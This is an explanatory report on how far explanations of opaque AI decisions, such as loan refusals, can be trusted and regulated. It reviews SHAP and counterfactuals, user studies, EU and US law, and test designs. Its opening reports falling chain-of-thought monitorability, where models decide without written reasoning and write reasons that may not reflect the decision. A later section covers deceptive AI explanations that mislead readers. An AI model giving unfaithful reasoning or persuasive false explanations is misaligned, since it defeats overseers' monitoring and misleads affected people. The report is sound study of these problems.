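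*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI itself as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for Astra. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says it did not intend Astra to write out its reasoning less often. The UK's AI minister, quoted in The Stack, said that Astra also has greater control over what appears in its reasoning. The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

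This weakens the main reason for trusting written reasoning, which is that a model cannot do hard tasks without it. A loan officer might spend 20 minutes on an application. Lending is not mathematics, but a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics internally may well be able to decide to refuse a loan before writing anything. The reasons it then writes could be sensible and relevant to the applicant's file without having affected the decision.

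### What a deployer can truthfully claim

A bank or hospital with an opaque model can use these tools to support some claims about the model, but those claims are narrower than the ones people usually want.

| Tool | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP values | How the difference from a stated reference group divides among the inputs, by SHAP's definition | What would happen if one input changed |
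| LIME and saliency maps | A lead for an investigator to follow up | The reason for a decision, without further tests |
| Counterfactual explanations | That a certain change would have reversed the decision, in this version of the model | That this was the main reason, or the easiest change to make |
| Attribution graphs and similar tools | That a concept influenced an output, if changing it in the model confirms this | That nothing else influenced the output |
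| Written reasoning | That the model wrote down a false fact or a bad plan, which someone should look into | That it had no reasons it did not write down |

The easiest explanations to read are often not the best supported. Lay people can follow a paragraph of written reasoning, but it may leave out what decided the case. Researchers can test attribution graphs with experiments, though Lindsey and colleagues warn that even their interface for exploring the graphs takes some time to learn. A deployer that chooses explanations because customers find them clear could easily end up with less faithful ones.

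Readability and faithfulness don't always conflict, though. A points score is both readable and faithful, because the customer reads the same calculation that decided her case. A counterfactual about an opaque model can also be plain and exactly true, but only because it covers so little. The bank could truthfully tell the refused applicant that its model would have approved her without the missed payment. If she asked whether anything else had counted against her, none of these tools would let the bank answer fully.

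## Whether lay people can tell a sound explanation from a bad one

The refused applicant usually has only the bank's explanation and what she knows about her own finances to go on. If the explanation is false, or true but does not justify the refusal, she has to notice this herself or find someone who will. Researchers have run many experiments on how well people notice such flaws. In most of them, researchers pay crowdworkers, members of the public who do short tasks online, to make decisions with an AI system's advice, and vary the explanation that comes with it.

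Much of this research measures only what people think of explanations. Zhang, An and colleagues' survey of 100 user studies, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), describes an earlier review in which questionnaires mostly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. *Evaluating Explainable AI* found that such ratings are a poor guide to how useful an explanation is. The more useful experiments test whether people can predict a system's output, catch its mistakes or resist a false explanation.

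### Predicting what a system will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model that added up weighted facts about each apartment, like a points score. The model used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

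In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. Those who were given a model guessed its predicted price for each new apartment before seeing it. The most accurate guesses came from people who could see the weights of a model that used two facts about each apartment. People who could see all the weights of an eight-fact model did worst, behind those who saw no weights. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models, but only for very short ones. Eight terms is not many for a credit score, yet seeing that many weights did not help people predict the model's output.

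van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) tested written explanations instead of visible weights. They invented a system that advised people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. The 45 participants, none of whom had diabetes, saw one of three versions. One version explained its advice with an if-then rule, such as a lower dose for anyone planning more than 17 minutes of exercise. Another gave examples of earlier situations, and the third gave no explanation. After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it.

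The rules helped people name the deciding factor, but neither type of explanation significantly helped them predict the advice. People who read the rules also felt they understood the system better. Across all participants, though, how well people thought they understood it did not correlate with how well they predicted its advice. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The false sense of understanding is still a concern, because an applicant who thinks she understands a refusal has little reason to ask for more information.

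People can also read too much into an explanation that is easy to follow. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) examines whether readers recognise what an explanation leaves out, and warns that they over-interpret it. The applicant would make this mistake if she assumed that correcting the record of her missed payment would lower her risk by that payment's SHAP value. The bank could add a note that the SHAP value does not predict the effect of a correction, but only if it foresaw the misunderstanding.

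### Catching a system's mistakes

Someone can predict a system's output well and still not notice that the output is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an imaginary apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1.05 million in total, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't, so their own estimates were worse. The researchers found the same result when they divided the prices by ten and repeated the experiment with 750 new people.

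This is probably because the numbers distracted participants from the apartment. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw the weights in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers showed some participants a text pointing out the unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

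This counts against the argument that people will find mistakes if they can read the model, but only for one type of mistake. The apartment's details were all correct, but the model weighted them wrongly. The applicant whose record contains a false missed payment has an easier task, because she only has to recognise that an entry is wrong.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, is more encouraging. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. To check an AI system's answer about a passage of text, for example, a person has to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question. People might reasonably accept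 the answer without checking it.

They tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

In the first study (340 participants), the highlighted route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), it reduced overreliance and made answers more accurate. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is fairly quick.

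The explanation's format mattered as much as its content. When the researchers wrote the route as a list ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did without any explanation. The list contained the same information but was tedious to check against the maze. When the researchers instead turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may not be zero, but the result suggests that people reject advice when they can easily see it is wrong.

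An explanation therefore seems to help people catch mistakes if it makes checking the answer easier than working it out themselves. It must also contain a visible fault when the answer is wrong. The maze explanations always did, because the researchers designed them that way, but an explanation of a lending model might not. If the model penalised the applicant for her neighbourhood but the bank cited her real debt ratio, she would find no fault in the explanation however carefully she read it.

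In a second insulin experiment, van der Waa and colleagues had 45 new participants choose doses with advice that was right two-thirds of the time. The correct rule was to raise the dose when the temperature was above 26 degrees, but the system raised it only above 31. The explanations described the system's rules accurately, but nothing in them showed that 31 was the wrong threshold. Participants could learn this only from the feedback they got during practice.

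People who saw explanations followed the advice more often than those who didn't, even though a third of the advice was wrong. The difference was clear for example-based explanations and barely significant for rule-based ones. Neither type led to significantly more correct decisions. So a faithful explanation can make advice more persuasive without helping the reader judge it. Similarly, a customer could learn exactly how her bank treats missed payments without learning whether it ought to treat them that way.

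Examples may help in other tasks. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two studies by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified cases, one with tabular data and one with text. One group worked without AI advice. A second saw an AI system's answer with the most important parts of the case highlighted, and a third saw the answer with examples. Only the examples improved people's overall performance. On the tabular task, the group that saw highlights did worse on average than the group without AI advice.

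An example gives a reader some way to judge the answer for herself, because she can compare it with the case, while highlights only direct her attention to parts of the case. This difference would fit the maze results, but it doesn't explain why examples didn't help significantly in the insulin experiment. That experiment was small, and people who saw examples did get the most decisions right, so the two results may not conflict.

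Some researchers have tried to make people think harder about AI advice. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, one earlier study used measures such as making people wait before they saw an explanation. These measures reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more correct advice, and they performed best in the versions they liked and trusted least. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested showing only part of the explanation. Its 474 participants found the shortest route through a network or corrected mistakes in a text. The study concludes that partial explanations could be valuable where reducing overreliance is critical, as in medical diagnosis. It also found that explanations helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped others.

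That last finding matters for a rule meant to protect everyone, because if explanations mostly help people who like working things out, an average improvement could hide a large group who gain nothing. But the evidence is mixed, as Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their largest mazes and did not find it.

### False explanations and long ones

All the explanations in the maze and insulin experiments were honest accounts of the system. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested false ones in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They showed 1,192 people 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated how true each statement was from 1 to 5, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only "true" or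 "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

Calling a false headline true raised people's belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. False explanations also reduced belief in true headlines more than verdicts alone did. They changed people's minds more than honest explanations did, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

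People who scored well on a test of careful reasoning were no better protected against false explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation. They may have overestimated how much they knew; the researchers did not test their knowledge.

False explanations were less effective at making participants believe a false headline when the stated reason didn't support the conclusion. Lay readers can apparently judge whether a reason would justify a claim if it were true, but they have much more trouble judging whether the reason is true. If a bank told the applicant that customers with her spending pattern often default, she would see why that counted against her but have no way to find out whether it was true.

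Researchers can also find it hard to check facts. In one of the study's published illustrations, the statement "The black box in a plane is black" counts as true and the explanation that it is bright orange counts as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines do not depend on this item, but people who had set out to verify every explanation missed the mistake.

The study probably overstates how often people would meet a convincing false explanation, because the researchers generated several for each statement and kept the best. But it may understate how persuasive such explanations can now be, since far better language models have replaced GPT-3. A bank's letter would also differ from a headline because the applicant already knows some of the facts.

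An explanation can mislead people without containing anything false. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

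AUC here measures the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models' confidence was useful for identifying doubtful answers, but readers got little of that information from the explanations.

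The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones, and some answers came with only a brief statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A". Longer text made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the brief statement, a difference too small to mean much.

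A score of 0.6 gives little protection. Suppose a bank sends 1,000 refusal letters, 100 of which give a false reason. Customers would score 0.6 if they questioned 60% of the false letters and 40% of the accurate ones. They would then question 60 false letters and 360 accurate ones, so only one complaint in seven would be about a false reason, and 40 customers would accept a false reason. This assumes customers judge the letters by their wording alone, as the participants mostly had to. A customer who can check their bank statements should do better.

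Plain statements of doubt worked better than long explanations. People's confidence fell when a model wrote that it was "somewhat sure", and fell further when it wrote that it was not sure. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's real confidence, people were noticeably better at judging whether its answers were right, although they did not get more of the exam questions right themselves. A bank could similarly tell a customer that her case was borderline. That would not explain the refusal, but it might help her decide whether to appeal.

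### Whether professionals do better

The experiments above tested members of the public, so they do not show whether a loan officer or a doctor would have done better. If professionals are no better at judging explanations, the case for a special lay standard is weaker. The problem would then lie in the explanations rather than the reader's lack of training, and expert review would not solve it, at least where the reviewer only reads what the system provides.

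The best evidence on professionals comes from a study that Buijsman describes, in which recruiters with a more accurate AI system checked less and did worse. The study tested advice rather than explanations, so it shows that professionals can rely on AI too much but not whether explanations would help them. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys that put doctors' rate of diagnostic error at about 10% to 15% and attribute three-quarters of those errors to faults in thinking. Doctors are evidently subject to the same biases as other people, but these figures don't compare them with lay people, who would surely misdiagnose far more often.

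If an explanation helps only when the reader can verify the answer, as the maze results suggest, professionals should do better when their training lets them verify it. Suppose an AI system marks a region of a scan as a possible tumour. The patient sees only a grey patch and could not tell a good explanation from a bad one, but a radiologist often could, because she can examine the region and form her own opinion.

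The radiologist has no such advantage in judging whether the explanation is faithful. She can see that the marked region looks like a tumour, but not whether the model flagged the scan because of that region or because of a label in the corner. Jacovi and Goldberg's point that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation applies to her as much as to her patient. To find out, she needs someone trained in machine learning, not medicine, to test the model.

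Professional knowledge also helps less with predictions about people. A parole officer knows more about prisoners than most of the public does, but he cannot tell from a risk score whether a particular prisoner will reoffend. His training may help him recognise that the score left out something important, such as a recent illness, but the prisoner would know that too, possibly sooner.

### From crowdworkers to a refused applicant

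Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues, in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, distinguish explanations that help developers find faults, help people make decisions with AI, or justify a decision to the person affected and help her appeal. They doubt that a single explanation can serve all these purposes. Most of the experiments concern the second purpose, and their participants choose whether to follow advice, whereas the refused applicant has to choose whether to contest a decision already made.

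The applicant also has a much stronger motive to check the explanation than a crowdworker does. In one of the maze studies, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. An applicant has far more at stake in a mortgage decision, so she would presumably put more effort into checking. The loan officer may have less reason to check, because he does not suffer if the refusal is wrong. Buijsman cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed AI advice even when it contradicted their own judgement and the information they had, often at other people's expense.

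A strong motive can also distort the applicant's judgement. She wants the refusal to be a mistake, and may reject a sound explanation because she dislikes it. The people in the mazes wanted to find the correct exit but did not care which one it was. Since these experiments studied people accepting wrong advice, they are little help in estimating how often applicants would reject sound explanations. Too much suspicion does less harm to the applicant than too little, since she mostly just loses time on an unsuccessful appeal, but a bank that receives thousands of unfounded complaints may review the justified ones less carefully.

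An applicant may also have weeks to examine an explanation, whereas participants in the maze studies were normally paid $4 for 20 minutes. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner with the wrong answer on his COMPAS form, discovered the error's probable effect by comparing his form with other prisoners'. Crowdworkers would not have done that much work for a few dollars. His case shows what a determined lay person can find out even about a secret score, but not how many people in his position would manage it.

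The applicant's greatest advantage is that she knows her own case. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which most participants had little expertise, and told them not to look up the answers to the trivia questions. Van der Waa and colleagues wanted participants who knew little about diabetes. An applicant can look up her payments, and she may remember why her income fell last spring. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how well people can catch a false entry in their own records. They are a better guide to how well people can judge a model's weights, because an applicant's records don't help her judge those.

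In some ways the crowdworkers had an easier task than the applicant. They practised on ten apartments or eighteen insulin decisions first, and often found out whether the system had been right. The applicant may receive one refusal in her life, with no practice and no feedback. A bank may also well have a reason to hide its model's faults from her, whereas researchers had no reason to hide them from the people in the maze and insulin studies.

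Most participants also could not ask questions. Zhang and colleagues note that most explanations are still static, although more researchers are now trying interactive ones. An applicant who could change an entry and see the new result would have something closer to the highlighted route through the maze, if the bank ran the same model it had used to refuse her.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* explores a cheaper way to test explanations, by replacing the human participants with AI models. But the models may be too good at the task. On the text task from Chen and colleagues' studies, they were so accurate without advice that an explanation could improve their accuracy only slightly. A bank that tested its letters this way might find that an AI model could follow them even though some customers could not.

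A more relevant experiment would give each participant their own credit file and a decision based on it. Researchers could plant a false entry in some files, change the model's weights for others, and leave the rest alone. They could then pay participants for successful appeals and deduct money for unfounded ones. If participants found the false entries but missed the altered weights, as the existing evidence suggests they would, lay people could usefully check the facts of a case, but someone else would have to check the model.

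## Whether a restriction can be written and enforced

A law that relies on lay people's judgement must allow for the limits of that judgement, and it must be clear enough for a court to apply to a company that resists. Europe and the United States already require explanations of some automated decisions, and both have faced companies whose explanations no outsider can verify.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

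An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had rated her a poor risk. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose rulings bind courts in every member state. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court calls the customer CK.

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to CK. The company had already sent her a score and told her that it weighted certain social and demographic facts equally. It went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from saying more. In October 2019 a federal court ruled against the company. The ruling became final, but the company told CK nothing new. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, and CK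 sued again.

The Vienna court that heard her case noticed that the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent her showed very good credit, yet the real assessment had led the phone company to conclude that she could not afford €10 a month. The score was apparently false, but the court could see this only because it contradicted the refusal. A false low score would have matched the refusal, and nobody would have had a reason to doubt it.

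An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what CK would need, including the personal data behind each factor, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. To let her verify this, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In February 2025, the CJEU took a different approach and held that EU data protection law entitles people to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also cannot refuse on the grounds that its calculation is too complicated to explain. The CJEU suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling CK how far a change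 in her data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had sent her.

This makes explanations easier to read but not easier to check. CK could have done little with a complex formula on her own, but an adviser could have used it to recalculate her score, which a short summary doesn't allow. The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation must contain enough for the person to tell whether it is true. The CJEU answered that question together with others, and its answer requires a true account but doesn't guarantee her the means to confirm it.

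If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, but the CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A legal commentary, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), welcomes disclosure to the authority as a first step but notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data. An authority that holds the real formula could rerun the customer's score to check whether the explanation was true. The ruling requires it to balance the customer's rights against the company's, but not to run this check.

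More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then went back to Vienna for a decision. Few people would pursue a case that long over a €10 phone contract, so companies can expect very few complaints if a restriction depends on individuals to bring them.

### The AI Act's duties to explain

The EU's AI Act requires different explanations for different readers. Sovrano and colleagues note that the provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation, which regulators can inspect. Under Articles 13 and 14, the deployer must receive instructions on what the system can do, where it fails, how to interpret its output and how people should oversee it. Under Article 86, an affected person can demand an explanation from the deployer.

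When a bank uses purchased AI to refuse a loan, the software company informs the bank about the AI, and the bank informs the applicant. Many financial firms only partly understand the AI they buy, so they can give applicants at most a partial explanation.

*Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not require that she be able to test what the bank tells her.

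Article 86 covers only systems on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, except those for critical infrastructure. It therefore gives a household no right to an explanation of a system that controls a gas valve. Systems that read medical scans usually count as high-risk under the separate rule for medical devices, so Article 86 gives patients no right to an explanation of those either. The article also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the right. It may mainly affect decisions in which a human takes part, since the data protection rule in CK's case covers decisions that a computer makes alone.

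The European Union postponed many of the Act's duties in July 2026. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, which includes credit scoring and hiring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates for the high-risk rules in general.

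It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The amendments do not list it among the postponed provisions, and artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not take effect until December 2027. Anyone who invokes Article 86 before then will probably face the objection that no system qualifies yet.

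Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs an opaque credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep it for years without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, as long as the model's design doesn't change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

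Prabhakar and colleagues warn against treating a written rule as proof of compliance. They note that the EU's approach depends on technical standards that are still incomplete and on authorities that have enough staff and can coordinate.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns someone down to state why. Under the Act's implementing regulation, the statement must be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", as quoted in WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. The duty applies whether the lender used AI, a points score or an employee's judgement.

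In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises consumer lending, said in *Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders who use AI must still give specific reasons for refusing credit. According to the circular, this requirement discourages lenders from discriminating, and customers who receive the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) concluded that a lender may break the law by using a model so complex that the lender cannot say why it refused someone.

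The CFPB (2022) circular comes close to banning opaque models, but lenders can easily avoid the restriction if regulators accept any stated reason for a decision, because SHAP can produce a list of reasons for almost any model. In a footnote, the CFPB noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must still be able to validate them. A strict regulator could use this requirement to exclude many opaque models, while a lenient one could accept a supplier's assurance that its explanations are accurate.

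The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that the circular was one of 67 guidance documents the bureau withdrew together, saying that it should not enforce or rely on them during a review.

Lenders must still give specific reasons after the circular's withdrawal, because the Act and its regulation require it. A refused borrower can still argue in court that a lender that cannot give true reasons has broken the law. But she can no longer cite the circular as the regulator's current view, and the lender has less reason to fear that the regulator will raise the issue itself.

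### Five possible criteria

None of these laws defines when a system is too opaque to use. A legislator who wanted a firmer restriction could choose among at least five criteria. Some have partial precedents, such as Germany's requirement that vote counts be checkable and the American rule that software advising doctors must let them review the basis for its advice.

| Criterion | Who assesses | How a deployer shows compliance | How a deployer could game it | What it would exclude |
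|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay comprehension test | A sample of people like those affected | They find planted mistakes without rejecting too many sound decisions | Tuning the wording to the test, or planting only obvious mistakes | Most opaque models that make predictions about people, and some long readable ones |
| Expert review | Qualified reviewers with access to the model | A signed report on the version in use | Hiring a lenient reviewer, or changing the model afterwards | Models in which reviewers find serious faults or cannot reach a conclusion |
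| Inherently interpretable models only | The regulator and anyone else who can read the model | Publishing the model and giving people their own inputs | Adding hundreds of terms, or hiding an opaque model inside one input | All opaque models, including scan readers, unless the law makes exceptions |
| A checkable result | The affected person or a helper she chooses | Offering a separate way to reach the right answer | Letting people check only the easy part, such as the arithmetic | Predictions that nobody can confirm in time, such as credit and parole scores |
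| Buijsman's limit on AI's role | An inspector who studies how staff reach decisions | Staff justify each decision without citing the AI's output | Writing the reasons after seeing the score | Opaque scores and recommendations that staff merely accept or override |

A bank could hide an opaque model inside one input of a readable formula. For example, it could publish a points score with four entries: income, debt ratio, missed payments and a "behaviour index" that a neural network calculates from years of card transactions. Anyone can read the short formula, but a customer who loses 90 points on the index learns almost nothing about why. A rule that allows only readable models therefore has to cover how the bank produces each input. That could also rule out useful arrangements, unless the law permits opaque steps whose output the customer can check, such as a list of her missed payments.

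A result that the affected person can check is the hardest criterion to fake, because that person does not have to trust the deployer's account. The criterion suits benefits that the law sets by formula. For an AI system that reads scans, it works only when the system raises an alarm, and it does not work for parole decisions.

Expert review can cover all these uses, but its strength depends on who chooses the reviewers and what they are allowed to see. A legislator could also publish a system's aims, error rates and known biases. Buijsman describes proposals for this kind of transparency. It would help people object to the system as a whole, but individual decisions would still be hard to challenge.

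### Buijsman's limit on AI's role

Buijsman would restrict what an opaque system does rather than ban the system. He argues that organisations should avoid opaque AI whose output is the same as the final decision, or close to it, and that people should make that decision on grounds they can explain without mentioning the AI. He presents this as a strong reason to redesign a process, not an absolute prohibition, so a legislator would have to turn it into a rule.

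One of his examples concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A system built by Zhang and colleagues in 2024 suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the doctor's uncertainty, instead of predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor decides from the test results, which she knows how to read. If the patient asks why he is getting treatment, she can answer fully without knowing why the system suggested those tests.

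In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, instead of the usual two radiologists, and the woman had further tests if either flagged it. This saved a great deal of work and found more cancers. But it fits Buijsman's limit less well than the sepsis system does, because if only the AI flags a scan, nobody can tell the woman why she has to come back. The next tests protect her by giving doctors evidence they can explain.

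The third example comes from a health insurer. An AI system scores each claim, and the insurer automatically pays those that score high enough. Employees assess the rest without AI help and without treating a low score as a sign that the claim is bad, and they pay a sizable share. Every rejected claimant can therefore get reasons from the person who made the decision.

A bank could copy this arrangement. Suppose it gets 1,000 loan applications, and an opaque model immediately approves 600. Loan officers decide the other 400 without seeing the model's scores and approve 150. Each of the 250 people they refuse can get a genuine explanation.

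The opaque model can still treat people unfairly by selecting who must see an officer. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, all equally likely to repay, and the model approves 350 of the men and 250 of the women. The officers then approve 37.5% of the remaining men and 37.5% of the remaining women. Overall, about 81% of men and 69% of women get a loan. No refusal letter would reveal this, because the officers treated everyone alike and gave honest reasons. The bank would also need an audit of the automatic approvals, and the insurer's regular accuracy checks would not necessarily catch such a gap.

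The arrangement also depends on whether the deployer can tolerate mistakes in people's favour. An insurer that pays a bad claim loses some money, but a parole board that automatically released everyone with a good score would risk other people's safety, so it would probably want an official to review those cases too.

An inspector could test whether officers decide for themselves by giving a sample of their files to colleagues who have no access to the scores. If the officers' decisions follow the scores much more closely than the colleagues' decisions do, the officers are probably seeing or guessing the scores, whatever reasons they write down.

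### Setting a pass mark for a comprehension test

A comprehension test is the most direct way to enforce a requirement that people be able to assess an explanation. The regulator would recruit people who resemble the bank's customers, show them refusals with the explanations the bank would send, and ask which refusals were wrong. The law need not require an explanation that suits every individual, since Sovrano and colleagues note that legal explanations may address an average patient or customer.

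The regulator needs to know which decisions were correct, but nobody knows which refused customers would have repaid. It would therefore have to plant mistakes, for instance by falsifying an entry in a file or giving one fact far too much weight.

Suppose readers flag 62% of the wrong refusals and 48% of the right ones. With 1,000 independent judgements of each kind, the 14-percentage-point gap would almost certainly not be due to chance. The bank could then truthfully say that people who read its explanations can tell wrong refusals from right ones better than by guessing.

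Now suppose that customers do equally well in real life, and that 50 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong.

| | Readers flag it | Readers accept it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| Right refusals | 456 | 494 | 950 |
| Total | 487 | 513 | 1,000 |

If everyone who flags a refusal challenges it, only 31 of the 487 challenges (about 6%) are sound. Someone who picked refusals at random would be right 5% of the time. Although the explanations' effect is statistically significant, they help customers very little.

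The overall share of correct answers would be an even worse pass mark, because a reader who accepts everything the bank says judges 950 of the 1,000 refusals correctly, while these readers judge only 525 correctly (31 + 494).

The regulator might instead require that a certain share of challenges be sound. If *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones that readers flag, and *f* the share of right ones they flag, then

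share of challenges that are sound = (e × h) / (e × h + (1 − e) × f)

A bank could get closer to the pass mark by making more mistakes. If it used a much worse model that got 200 of every 1,000 refusals wrong, the same readers would flag 124 wrong refusals and 384 right ones. About 24% of their challenges would be sound, up from 6%, although they would be no better at judging the explanations.

A better pass mark would set separate limits for *h*, the share of wrong refusals that readers flag, and *f*, the share of right refusals that they flag. How much the law restricts would depend on those limits. If 5% of refusals are wrong and readers flag 62% of them, at least half of all challenges will be sound only if readers flag no more than about 3% of the right refusals. The experiments on lay readers give little reason to think that ordinary explanations of an opaque model would meet that standard,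 so the rule would work almost as a ban. With much looser limits, the regulator would certify explanations that barely help readers tell wrong refusals from right ones.

One solution is to test people only on what they have a fair chance of checking. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong refusals result from false entries in customers' records, and customers who see their records notice 80% of these. Suppose customers also wrongly dispute an entry in 2% of the other 980 files. They would then make 16 sound challenges and about 20 unsound ones, so almost half would be sound. The other 30 errors come from the model, and the law would have to make someone else responsible for finding them.

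Low scores on a comprehension test are not a reason to abolish appeals. If a bank employee needs half an hour to review a challenge and always recognises a mistake, 487 challenges take about 244 hours and correct 31 refusals, or nearly eight hours for each correction. To find as many mistakes by reviewing refusals at random, the employee would have to check about 620 files, which would take 310 hours. The customers' challenges therefore save about a fifth of the work, but they leave 19 mistakes that the bank would find if it spent 500 hours reviewing all 1,000 files. A parole board with a few hundred cases a year could reasonably review every refusal, but a bank with a million applications would do better to combine appeals with an audit of the model.

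### Wording that passes the test

A company that has to pass a comprehension test will look for wording that passes. If the test measures whether people understand a letter or find it helpful, a language model can write a letter that scores well even if it is false. False explanations written by a much older model have already made false headlines more believable.

Planted mistakes make this harder, because a letter that makes a wrong refusal sound reasonable lowers the share of mistakes that readers catch, which counts against the bank. The regulator would have to choose the mistakes itself, keep them secret and change them regularly. It would also need to generate the test letters with the same software used for real customers' letters, or the bank could write careful explanations for the test and careless ones afterwards.

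Even a true explanation can lead someone to a false conclusion. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn more, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. The bank may be right that the model would approve someone with $14,000 whose other details matched hers. But a complicated model might refuse the same person at 34, or with $15,000. She assumes the model behaves sensibly between and beyond the two cases the bank told her about, and she has no way to check.

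Günther and colleagues propose that the provider add an "explanation card" stating when the advice holds. One of their cards, for a model trained on German credit data, advises a customer to open a savings account with at least 100 marks. According to the card, the advice still holds if she saves more, but only while she has no checking account, and a new job or more dependants might change the result. The provider has to work out these limits, so the customer no longer needs to know which conclusions are safe to draw.

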